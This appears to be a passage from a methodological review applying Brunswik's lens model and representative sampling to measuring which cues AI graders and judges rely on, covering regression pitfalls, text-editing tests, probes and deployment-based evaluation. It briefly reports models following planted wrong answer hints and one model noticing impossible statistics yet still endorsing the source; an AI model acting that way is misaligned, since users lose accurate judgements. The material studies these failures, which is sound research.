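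A cue that the researcher does not code causes a larger error. Suppose the same grader, who uses only substance, marks the earlier population of essays, where length and substance correlate at 0.5. The table shows the weights on length that an ordinary regression would find with unlimited data and no ridge penalty.

| What the researcher codes | Grader's apparent weight on length | Quality's apparent weight on length |
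|---|---|---|
| Length and exact substance | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Length and a noisy rating of substance | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Length only | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the bottom row, length takes on 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 of weight that belongs to substance, so the grader appears to use length when it never does. Comparing the grader's weights with quality's doesn't reveal the mistake, because quality's weight on length is inflated too. A researcher would conclude that the grader weights length correctly, when it actually gives length too little weight.

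The middle row assumes that 70% of the variation in the ratings reflects real differences in substance, a level many researchers would consider acceptable. Length still gets a false weight, because it carries some of the information about substance that the ratings miss.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. They simulated 120 days on which researchers knew only how hot people said they felt, a measure with a reliability of 0.40. When they controlled for these ratings, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 simulations. Controlling for the actual temperature removed the link.

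Larger samples make this worse, because they give a precise estimate of the wrong weight. This is a particular danger with language models, which can easily supply thousands of decisions. Using another model to code the cues adds more errors. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) compared three models with an exact computer test on ten simple text features. The best model agreed with the test 94% of the time, and 85% of the time for features that combined two conditions or involved a negation.

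Coding more of the text reduces the problem but creates another. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, study how one feature of a text affects readers when researchers can only approximate the rest. They show that the error from leaving something out satisfies

error² ≤ σ² ν² C_Y² C_D²

Here σ² measures how badly the coded features predict the readers' responses. ν² grows when the coded features almost determine whether the feature of interest is present, so that the data contain few fair comparisons. C_Y and C_D are the researcher's assumptions about how much the missing language could explain about the responses and the feature, respectively. A fuller description of the text usually lowers σ² but raises ν². For example, if long essays almost always have more substance, coding substance thoroughly leaves few pairs of essays that differ only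 in length.

A researcher can use the formula to calculate how strong a missing cue would have to be to reverse the sign of a result, but not to identify the cue. If a weak missing cue could reverse the sign of a small weight on length, that weight is poor evidence that the model relies on length.

### Rules that a weighted sum misses

A linear regression can also miss real reliance on a cue. A grader might add marks for length when an essay has above-average substance and subtract them when it has below-average substance. If the cues are normally distributed, the two effects cancel and the weight on length is exactly zero, although length affects almost every mark. Thresholds cause a different distortion. If a model rejects every loan longer than four years and otherwise ignores duration, the regression will assign a small weight to each extra month.

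Researchers can add terms for combinations of cues, but the number of terms grows quickly. The 45 features in the human rights study form 990 pairs, almost as many as the study had cases. A researcher therefore needs either some reason to suspect that a particular combination matters or far more data.

### Are fitted weights the ground truth?

Weller and Barkett call the fitted weights "the behavioral ground truth", independent of the model's self-reports. They are right that a plausible explanation cannot disprove a pattern of decisions. But the ground truth is the decisions themselves, and the weights fitted to them also depend on which cues the researchers coded, what kind of rule they fitted and which cases they used. Weller and Barkett acknowledge much of this in their limitations, writing that a different set of cues could change the measured policy.

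The captured weights can still predict decisions well in similar cases, even when they don't explain how the decisions were made. Take the grader who ignored length, whose captured weight for length was 0.40 when only length was coded. Someone using that weight would correctly predict that longer essays will tend to get higher marks, but would be wrong to conclude that adding empty sentences to an essay would raise its mark.

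A cue's influence is easy to test directly in a structured profile. A researcher can change only the foreign-worker entry in each loan record, ask the model again and count how many decisions change, much as Wu and Xiao did when they replaced proxy values. This would show whether the attribute affects Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions as much as its self-report indicates, even though the attribute rarely varies in the original data.

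### Testing a weight by editing the text

Prose is harder to edit because a sentence has no separate entry for each cue. Ravuru and Srivastava's automated method, UNMASK, searches for suspicious features in natural cases, then edits the texts to test those features. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models they had trained to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Models often learn shortcuts on this task. For example, the first sentence is more likely to imply the second when they share many words, and a contradiction is more likely when the second contains a word such as "never".

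GPT-4o proposed 625 possible shortcuts, each written as a rule that a computer could check exactly. The researchers removed faulty and duplicate rules, tested the rest on separate data, and kept ten features that were associated with one of the three answers. These associations in the data do not show that either model used the features.

The next step used natural counterexamples, which are conflict cases that already exist in the data. For a feature associated with contradiction, these are pairs that have the feature but whose sentences do not contradict each other. If a model labels these pairs "contradiction" more often than it does pairs without the feature, it may be relying on the feature. Both models showed this pattern for all ten features.

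The test is still observational, because pairs with the feature may differ from other pairs in other ways. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore had GPT-4o rewrite pairs to remove the feature without changing the correct answer. A program confirmed that the feature was gone, and a second language model checked the answer without being told what it should be. The researchers counted a feature as a cause if removing it lowered the tested model's probability for the associated answer by more than 3 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

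Nine features met this standard for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and three training runs of each model gave the same result. The table shows four of the ten features. The odds ratio compares the odds of the associated answer with and without the feature, and the last two columns show the effect of editing.

| Feature | Associated answer | Odds ratio | Average change for BERT, in points | Confirmed for |
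|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implies | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negative word in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was", then "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

The strength of an association in the data poorly predicted its effect on the models. Four features that RoBERTa had seemed to use in natural cases failed the editing test. For three of them, RoBERTa's average change was below 3 points.

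It is less clear whether BERT uses the feature with the highest odds ratio. Its average effect on BERT was about as large as the confirmed effect of negative words, but the feature occurred so rarely that the test used only 27 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculated that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting such an effect.

They also tested words such as "excellent" and "awful" in film reviews. The words predicted the reviewers' opinions well, but removing them hardly changed BERT's classifications, and none of the 13 features tested met the standard. BERT may still use such words, because the edits had to preserve the review's opinion and so left other expressions of praise or blame that BERT could use instead. Brunswik's vicarious functioning, in which one cue replaces another, would produce this result. Determining whether a model has registered a cue that does not change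 its answer requires evidence from its internal states.

### What edited texts can get wrong

An edit is a fair test only if it changes the cue and nothing else that matters. Ravuru and Srivastava had a person check 100 accepted edits. Of these, 98 had removed the feature and 94 had left the correct answer unchanged. Five of the 50 edits to sentence pairs had shifted the meaning, for example by softening "never" to "rarely".

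That 10% error rate is a concern because the measured effects are only 7 to 15 points. If one edit in ten changed the correct answer, a perfect reader's average probability for the old answer could fall by up to 10 points. The five cases were borderline, so the distortion is probably smaller. These errors also cannot explain why BERT changed its answers and RoBERTa did not, because both models received the same edited pairs.

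Removing one feature often removed others too. GPT-4o usually edited all the features in a pair together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each one contributes. In a separate test on abusive online comments, all ten features appeared to influence BERT when the edits removed several at once, but the effect of interjections was no longer statistically significant when the edits removed only one feature.

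Rewriting can also improve a text in ways that nobody requested. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* by testing a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite those reviews to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and a reward model gave the new versions higher scores. Comparing the originals with the rewrites therefore made it seem that starting with a vowel lowered a review's score.

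Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the text twice. The second rewrite restores the initial vowel but not the spelling mistakes, so comparing the two rewrites isolates the effect of the vowel. The estimated effect stayed near zero however many mistakes the researchers had added. Bharadwaj and colleagues use the same principle when they compare rewritten answers. When Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to several leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short answers had suggested.

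Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the correct average effect if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score does not depend on the feature under test. Spelling corrections fit these conditions well. Length fits them less well, because a rewriter has to add something to make an answer longer and remove something to make it shorter. The score may then rise because the added material is useful, or fall because it is repetitive, rather than because the answer is longer. A tester can check for this by lengthening the same answer in several ways, with examples, qualifications or repeated points, and comparing the scores. If the effect changes with the kind of material, the test has not isolated length.

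## Can a model recognise a cue and still not use it?

A weight estimated from a model's decisions can show that its answers hardly vary with a cue, but not why. Suppose an AI grader's marks barely depend on whether an essay's evidence supports its claims. The test essays may all be equally well supported, so the cue doesn't vary. The grader may be unable to tell good support from bad, or it may be able to tell but mark by something else. It may also use the cue in the wrong direction in some essays, for example by rewarding unsupported claims because they sound confident, which can offset its correct use in others and leave the weight near zero.

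Whether a model is wrong to rely on a proxy depends on why it does so. In the earlier essay example, relying heavily on length is an error if the grader can recognise substance, but it may be the best available policy if the grader cannot.

### Naming the better source and following it

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measured recognition and use separately. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagree and gave them to 13 models. In one type of scenario, a trusted record states which cabinet held a binder at 10:00, and two observers later report different cabinets. One observer has a history of seven correct reports out of eight, and the other has four out of eight.

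One prompt asks which observer had the higher proportion of correct reports. Another asks which cabinet the evidence better supports. The model answers each prompt without seeing its answer to the other, so naming the better observer cannot remind it to follow that observer. The researchers then exchange the two histories, leave the rest of the scenario alone and calculate the history-swap effect:

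Δ_hist = Pr(B | LH) − Pr(B | HL)

B is the second observer's answer. LH means the second observer has the better history, and HL means the first does. The effect is 100 percentage points if the model always sides with the better observer, and zero if exchanging the histories doesn't change how often it answers B. The table gives the two effects, in percentage points, for seven of the models on the 300 most closely matched scenarios.

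| Model | Named the better observer | History swap | Paragraph order | Accuracy once verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | −8.2 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | −43.7 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | −13.8 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | −2.3 | 96.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 | 98.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | −0.2 | 100% |

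All seven models could name the better observer, yet their swap effects ranged from 0 to 100 points. The effects barely changed when the analysis included only scenarios in which the model had named the right observer under both histories. Qwen3.5-27B's effect stayed at 0.7 points, and Claude Opus 4.7's moved from 33.0 to 33.1.

The recognition score overstates how well some models recognise the cue. When both observers had the same history, Qwen3.8-27B said so at most 3% of the time, and in a separate test it recovered both exact counts in only 36% of pairs. A model can thus rank two histories without recognising how much they differ, and the right weight depends on that difference.

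Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these choices, so the swap effect measures utilization without a reference standard. Treating each observer's history as their chance of being right gives a rough standard. The weaker observer (4/8) then adds no information, and the stronger one multiplies the odds of the reported cabinet by (7/8)/(1/8) = 7. With no other evidence, the best choice always follows the stronger observer, and the ideal effect is 100 points. But the trusted record places the binder in one cabinet at 10:00. A model that put the chance of a later move below one in eight would be right to follow that record whatever the histories, and its effect would be zero. The contrast between GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B is therefore stronger evidence that they use the cue differently than that either is making a mistake.

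A single choice also doesn't show how a model will respond to more evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares models with a Bayesian reference that discounts an unreliable source's claim from the start and drops it once new observations contradict it. Gemma-3-12B discounted the claim but kept it after the contradicting observations, while Qwen3-8B did not discount it at first but dropped it when they arrived.

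### Following a cue that means nothing

Paragraph order has no evidential value in these scenarios, so a model should not rely on it at all. The researchers rearranged the paragraphs without changing the stated time of any event. Negative figures in the table mean that the model favoured an answer more when its supporting paragraph came last. Qwen3.5-27B did so by 43.7 points, almost as large an effect as that of event time (52.3 points), which is a sensible cue because the 10:00 record supersedes a report about 08:00. InternVL3.5-14B favoured an answer more when its supporting paragraph came first, by 39.4 points.

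Averages can hide part of this error. GPT-5.4's average effect of −13.8 combines almost no effect for early events (−1.7) with a large effect for late ones (−26.0).

When a further trusted record stated where the binder was at 14:00, these differences nearly disappeared from the accuracy scores, and all seven models in the table were right at least 96% of the time. A test made only of such cases would give Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol the same perfect score, although one ignored the observers' histories and the other always followed them.

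### Changing the use without changing the evidence

Zhang and colleagues then tried to change how three Qwen models used the cues. Just before the final question, they added irrelevant text, a restatement of the relevant facts in prose, or the same facts organised by source. In a last condition, they added the organised facts followed by a rule to consider reliability, quality, independence and event time, and not to let paragraph order alone decide. The table gives the history-swap effect across all 500 scenarios.

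| Addition to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and the rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating facts already in the prompt made the larger models use them more, so their earlier low use did not reflect a fixed inability. The rule had a bigger effect, but because it stated that reliability mattered, the gain may reflect following an instruction as much as better weighing. The smallest model never responded to the histories, but under the rule its sensitivity to whether two reports came from independent evidence rose from 36 to 58 points. Accuracy on verified scenarios was 100% in every condition.

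Irrelevant text also changed cue use. It cut the effect of paragraph order from 41.8 to 16.0 points in Qwen3.5-27B and raised it from 16.7 to 34.9 in Qwen3.5-9B. However, some neglect persisted in a separate test, where Qwen3.8-27B's history-swap effect stayed at zero even when the researchers wrote out each observer's exact number of correct reports.

### Recognition that disappears in context

A model that can name the better observer when asked may not encode the difference otherwise. Researchers can check this in open models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact about a text from the numbers a model computes as it processes the text. A probe is similar to the regressions in the lens model, but it uses internal states instead of recorded cues. Researchers train it on cases with known answers and test it on others.

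Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a confidence interval that was far too narrow for its sample of 2,400. When asked to review that claim on its own, the models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. Pradhan and Goley then put claims with impossible statistics into workplace discussions among four sources. Averaged over three subjects, a source gained about 74% as much influence from impossible figures as from valid ones.

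Probes on two of the models could separate valid from impossible figures when the claim was presented alone, scoring 0.87 and 0.88 where 0.5 is chance. When the claim appeared in the discussion, they scored 0.52 and 0.56. The models may not have registered the flaw there, but the probes would also score near chance if the models represented it in a form the probes could not read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly did sometimes notice the flaw and ignore it. It questioned the narrow interval in 29% of its written reasoning, and in about half of those cases it still endorsed the source.

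A checklist of the exact statistical checks helped only crudely. It reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on sources with impossible figures by 0.39, but also reduced its reliance on sources with valid figures by 0.18, on a scale where 1 means adopting the source's estimate and 0 means adopting the others' estimate. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which is a little too strong for Opus 4.5, because its reliance on the impossible figures fell about twice as much as its reliance on the valid ones.

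### Two lenses in series

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, splits the judge's side of Brunswik's lens into two stages. The model first encodes a text's cues in its internal states, then uses those states to produce an answer. Researchers can only infer a human judge's cue use from the judgements, but they can record and replace every internal state of an open model.

In the main test, six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The base models had learned only to predict text, while the post-trained versions had been trained further on example dialogues and preferences to act as assistants. The texts were chat messages cut to 25 words, newspaper passages and textbook summaries. For each text, Laubrock recorded how much more probable the model made the answer "AI" than "human".

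Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, measures how well such scores separate two classes. The measure is called sensitivity:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, and z converts that chance into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means no separation, a d′ of 1 means the AI text scores higher 76% of the time, and a negative d′ means human texts tend to score higher. A general tendency to answer "human" lowers all scores equally, so it doesn't change d′. In pilot work, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 called few AI messages "AI", but its confidence ratings were still higher for AI messages than for human ones 69 to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt.

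The table compares the median sensitivity of probes with that of the six models' own answers, all with the same plain prompt.

| Texts | Probes | Answers of base models | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Newspaper passages | 2.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The internal states contained enough information to separate the texts, but the answers barely reflected it. Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average fall was 0.29 when two other wordings were included. These figures describe graded preferences, but in 23 of the 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. A user would mostly have seen a model that almost always said "human" or almost always said "AI".

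A lens model analysis of the chat messages showed that two post-trained models used cues in the wrong direction. Matching (G) between the models' weights and the correct ones was −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B and −0.61 for Qwen3 8B. Both models treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI, although these were more common in the human messages. Laubrock suggests that the models may hold an outdated stereotype of AI prose as formal and elaborate. That cannot fully explain the result, because Qwen3's base model already had a G of −0.53 and OLMo 2 weighted the same properties correctly after fine-tuning.

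To find out where post-training had acted, Laubrock copied internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of the model Apertus 1.5. On the textbook summaries, the base version had a sensitivity of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. Halfway through the network, swapping the states at the words of the summary barely changed these values. Copying the base version's states at the question and answer cue raised the fine-tuned version to 0.41, and the reverse copy lowered the base version to −0.42. By that depth, the versions differed in how they used the text to answer the question. In earlier layers, the states at the summary also carried part of the difference, so post-training had changed how the model encoded the text as well.

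### Post-training can repair a judgement too

The result reversed for negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, but Apertus's base version ordered them backwards (−0.88), apparently because it responded to whether the city and country belong together and not to the word "not". After post-training, Apertus reached the test's maximum score (4.54) and OLMo 2 rose from 0.80 to 3.10. Two other base models already judged the statements perfectly, and one of them became slightly worse after post-training.

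Training data may explain the difference. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test the idea, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 news articles labelled as human or AI. The table shows the sensitivity of the resulting answers.

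| Test texts | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar news articles | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper passages | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on three kinds of text but inverted them on the chat messages. Probes trained on the chat messages could still separate them afterwards, so the model still had the information. The model had learned cues that were valid for news, and some of these pointed the other way in chats. A probe trained only on news also ranked the chats backwards, and its scores on them correlated at 0.68 with the retrained model's answers. Training on labels from one population can therefore lead a model to misuse the same cues in another.

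The experiment shows that a small set of labels can set the direction of cue use, but it does not show what caused the original decline. Training on the conversations alone did not reproduce that decline.

Other evidence suggests that post-training adjusts how models use cues they could already process. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, added hints such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions where B was wrong. The attention heads (components that pass information between words) that carried these hints already existed in base models. The hints' influence grew between preference training and the final reinforcement-learning stage in 12 of 13 comparisons. Post-training as a whole did not always make models more susceptible, since with plain-text prompts four of six post-trained models followed the hints less often than their base versions.

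Gupta and colleagues weakened this influence by reducing one model's attention to the hint to a tenth of its original level. This removed 75% of the errors added by wrong hints and 76% of the accuracy gained from correct hints.

### What a probe cannot show

A probe can find information in a model's states that the model does not use. For the chat messages, a classifier that only counted words reached a sensitivity of 1.73, higher than the typical probe, and a probe on the text's initial encoding, before any processing by the network, reached 1.48. The probes may therefore have detected ordinary differences in wording that were still present in the model's states, rather than anything like a belief about authorship. The probes were also trained on labelled examples, from which they could learn which wording went with which kind of author, and the models had no such labels.

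Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt gave the models some information about which way the cues pointed, and sensitivity on the chat messages rose reliably in 8 of 11 conditions. Part of the failure therefore came from not having that information, so calling it concealed knowledge would be misleading.

Copying internal states provides stronger evidence of use because it changes the answer directly, but it can also create effects that neither model shows alone. Some of Laubrock's hybrids, for example, scored outside the range of both original models. All six models were small by current standards, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may read out authorship better.

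### Finding the cause of a low weight

These methods complement a lens analysis of answers because each can separate causes that produce similar cue weights. In the earlier example, the grader's marks barely depend on the support for an essay's claims. An outsider can show the grader two passages and ask which is better supported. If it chooses well, it can recognise the cue, at least when asked. If the grader is an open model, a probe can then check whether the difference is still readable from its internal states while it marks whole essays, which the direct question cannot establish. Editing the support in an essay, or copying the corresponding internal states, tests whether the cue affects the mark and in which direction.

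Whether a model recognises a cue doesn't determine how much weight the cue deserves, but it can change how to fix the model. Suppose a grader marks answers by length alone. If it cannot recognise substance, penalising length would remove the only useful information it has. If it recognises substance but doesn't use it, further training could teach it to weight both cues correctly.

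## How can test situations be sampled to represent real use?

Brunswik demonstrated representative design in a 1944 study that sampled moments from one student's life. Over four weeks, an experimenter stopped Johanna Goldsmith, a graduate student at Berkeley, at random intervals at home, on campus or in the street. Each time, she estimated whatever length was most conspicuous to her at that moment, and the experimenter added his own estimate as a control. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design*, describe a stop at which she chose a second-floor window and guessed three and a half feet. Dhami and colleagues put the total at 180 situations, but the near-perfect correlation between her estimates and the true sizes was based on only 93.

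To sample situations for an AI test or a study of perception, the tester must define the reference class, find a list or process from which to draw cases (the sampling frame), decide what counts as one case, draw the sample, establish the correct answers, and check that the cues have kept their usual values and correlations. Brunswik handled several of these steps well. The student chose the objects at randomly selected moments, so he could not favour cases that suited his theory, and the correct answers came from measurement. But he conceded that he had not defined the reference class precisely. Because the student named whatever caught her eye, the sample represents the lengths she noticed, which may have been larger or nearer than most around her.

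### Defining the reference class

A cue that works well in one reference class can fail in a smaller class within it. Hoffrage and Hertwig show this with the question of which of two German cities has more people. They measure a cue's validity as the percentage of correct answers it gives when it distinguishes the two cities, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Cue | Validity among the 65 cities above 100,000 inhabitants | Validity among the 16 cities above 300,000 |
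|---|---|---|
| Football team in the national league | 90% | 65% |
| Intercity railway station | 77% | 0% |
| University | 70% | 64% |
| National pension offices | 76% | 87% |

A validity of 0% means that in every pair where only one city had a station, the larger city was the one without it. There were probably few such pairs, since most big cities have a station. The validity of the other eleven cues in the analysis also changed, by an average of 10.3 percentage points.

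The boundary of the set from which questions are sampled can change what a study seems to show about people. Hoffrage and Hertwig report an experiment in which Austrian students compared the populations of American cities and rated their confidence in each answer. One group saw random pairs of cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants. These students seemed realistic, with an average confidence of 70.7% and 72.3% of their answers correct. Another group also saw random pairs, but the minimum was 400,000 inhabitants. These students seemed overconfident, with an average confidence of 73.6% and only 61.5% of their answers correct. Each of these groups had only ten students, but four further groups showed the same pattern.

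In the earlier population of essays, length correlates with quality at 0.40. If the cues and the noise are normally distributed and a school sends only the longer half of its essays to the AI grader, the correlation among those essays is about 0.25. The correct weights on length and substance stay the same, but length varies less, so it predicts quality less well. A tester who sampled from all the essays would overestimate how useful length is to this grader.

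Hoffrage and Hertwig admit they have no general rule for choosing the right class. Any sample that represents one class is biased relative to some larger or smaller one. They suggest practical workarounds, such as choosing a small class and testing all of it (every African state, for example), or counting how often people encounter different objects in newspapers and mail.

AI testers have an advantage here because they can often name the setting where people will use a model. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose a procedure for describing that setting before choosing any test. An organisation interviews the people who will use the system or be accountable for it, maps their work, and writes a short brief on who makes which decisions, under what pressures, and what evidence would show success or harm.

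Holmes and colleagues give the invented example of a railway company that wants an AI system to rank applicants for jobs as operations controllers, with a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about the candidates. According to the sample brief, recruiters use the chatbot for borderline or surprising candidates and during hiring meetings. A random sample of all applications would suit a test of the ranking system but not of the chatbot, because recruiters would ask the chatbot about harder and more unusual cases. Nobody has yet shown that such briefs lead to better samples, and Holmes and colleagues call for trials in real deployments.

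### Finding the cases and the correct answers

The sampling frame determines which cases have any chance of selection. The frame might be a school's archive for an essay grader, or usage logs for a chatbot. Cases missing from the frame can differ from those in it. For instance, if teachers upload only typed essays, random sampling from the archive will not show how the grader treats transcribed handwritten essays.

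Sampling prompts gives long conversations more influence than sampling conversations does. Suppose 90 conversations contain one prompt each and 10 contain eleven. The long ones make up 10% of the conversations but supply 110 of the 200 prompts, or 55%. Prompts are the natural unit for estimating how often an answer is bad, and conversations are the natural unit for estimating how often a whole conversation goes badly. For an agent that edits files or sends messages, the natural unit is often the whole task, since an early mistake can ruin everything that follows.

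Prompts from the same conversation also tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. If each conversation contributes m prompts and outcomes within a conversation correlate at ρ, a sample of n prompts is worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent prompts. For example, with a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 prompts from 100 conversations of ten are worth about 357 independent prompts.

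Each sampled case needs a correct answer, but the cases with known answers may not be typical. A court learns whether a defendant absconds on bail only if it releases him. A test built from known outcomes would therefore represent the defendants judges considered safe to release, and the cues might predict absconding better or worse among those they detained.

Cleaning the data can also make a random sample unrepresentative. Suppose that in 2% of 1,000 essays, length suggests the wrong mark. The tester discards every essay on which two human raters disagree. This removes 5% of the ordinary essays but half of these conflict cases, because length swayed one rater and not the other. The cleaned sample has 931 ordinary essays and 10 conflict cases, which now make up only 1.1% of it. This change might not show up in a comparison of essay lengths before and after cleaning, since most of the essays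 are still either short and weak or long and strong. The tester should also compare the correlations between the cues, and examine some of the discarded essays closely enough to settle on a mark.

### Ways of choosing cases

Brunswik preferred random sampling, which gives every case in the reference class an equal chance of selection. He also accepted quotas and strata, in which the tester divides the class into groups and takes some cases from each, though he thought they gave only a "primitive type of coverage". Dhami and colleagues class both as non-probability methods. But a stratified sample, unlike a quota filled with whatever cases are convenient, supports the same kind of inference as a simple random sample if the tester draws at random within each group and knows each group's size. Testing the whole class avoids sampling error but is feasible only when the class is small or the answers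 are easy to check.

Hammond proposed bringing representative design back into the laboratory by measuring the number of cues in the real task and their values, correlations and validities, then constructing cases with the same statistics. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which 21 highway engineers judged the safety of 40 roads. The researchers described each road by ten cues, such as lane width, taking eight from official records and measuring two from videotapes. The criterion for safety was each road's accident rate over seven years.

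Generated test cases can be representative only in the cues that the researcher has measured. A tester could generate essays in which length and substance correlate at 0.5, as in the classroom, but these might lack the spelling mistakes, borrowed phrases and abandoned arguments that graders also use as cues in real essays. This is a serious limitation when the test is meant to show whether a model relies on a proxy that nobody has thought to record.

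Hybrid designs combine sampling with deliberate changes. For a 1937 study of schematic faces, Brunswik and a colleague combined facial features factorially and then dropped the combinations that looked unrealistic. Someone testing an AI grader could instead start with a random sample of real essays and add padding to copies of them. The originals would show how accurate the grader is in ordinary use, and the padded copies would show whether length itself changes the grades. Brunswik regretted that hybrids would be more popular than fully representative designs, but he used them himself and thought they were often desirable.

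### What Brunswik's followers did

Dhami and colleagues reviewed 143 policy-capturing studies published up to July 1999 to see whether researchers who endorsed representative design had used it. They counted 74 of the studies as Brunswikian because those studies cited work by Brunswik or his school.

| | Brunswikian studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 74 | 69 |
| Used real cases | 32 (43%) | 13 (19%) |
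| Used hypothetical cases | 42 (57%) | 56 (81%) |
| Hypothetical cases that combined the cues factorially | 33 of 42 (79%) | 43 of 56 (77%) |
| Hypothetical cases that combined the cues representatively | 3 of 42 (7%) | 7 of 56 (13%) |

Brunswik's followers used real cases more than twice as often as other researchers did. In at least 12 of their 32 studies with real cases, they sampled the cases at random, and in another 12 they did not report how they chose them. When they invented cases, however, they followed his method no more closely than other researchers did. They did not screen out implausible cases in any of their 33 studies that used factorial combinations. In 23 of the 42 studies with hypothetical cases, the researchers still described the cases as realistic.

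Dhami and colleagues suggest that the work of measuring a real environment deterred researchers from using representative design, and that statistical convenience played a part. Leading methodologists of the school had endorsed removing the correlations between cues to make the regression weights more precise. Many psychologists may also never have encountered representative design. Dhami and colleagues examined 43 textbooks on research methods. Almost all stressed the need for a representative sample of people, but only seven mentioned sampling the materials that people judge, and only one explained representative design.

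### Replaying real conversations

Representative sampling is also uncommon in AI evaluation. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and distinguished tasks from actual operation, tasks sampled from a distribution that represents real use, and tasks designed by researchers. It sorted the papers into six approaches. Four typically used designed tasks, and none typically used representative samples. Benchmarking accounted for 57% of the papers, while studies of real-world impact accounted for 3.2%. These percentages are only a rough guide to the field, because Burden and colleagues chose the papers partly for their variety.

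OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* method, published in June 2026, samples from real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an older model, deletes the older model's reply and has a new model write another. It searches the new replies for undesired behaviour and uses the frequency to forecast how often that behaviour will occur after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI measures the frequency in real traffic and compares it with the forecast. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, contrasts this method with the usual pre-release tests, for which developers often choose prompts because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Those prompts can reveal how a model fails under stress, but not how often users will encounter the failure.

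The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method correctly predicted trends in errors 92% of the time in tests on GPT-5 models with anonymised conversations. According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the method's forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur were wrong by an average factor of 1.75. If a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, an error of that size means a forecast of about 6 or 18. This is precise enough to tell a common fault from a rare one, but not to detect a small improvement.

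The sample represents what people asked the older model. In a long conversation, the user's later messages respond to that model's earlier answers, so the new model is tested on an exchange it did not shape. Users may also bring different tasks to a better model. Using recent conversations reduces this second problem, and the comparison after release shows how much of it remains.

OpenAI acknowledges that privacy usually prevents laboratories from sharing users' conversations, the best sampling frame, with academics or safety organisations. It therefore tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average error rose to a factor of 2.44, The Daily Pac reports, though the forecasts still identified the better of two models more often than chance. The public conversations may differ from current use in who wrote them, when, or both.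 An outsider could use them to look for large faults, but would have to treat the estimated frequencies as approximate.

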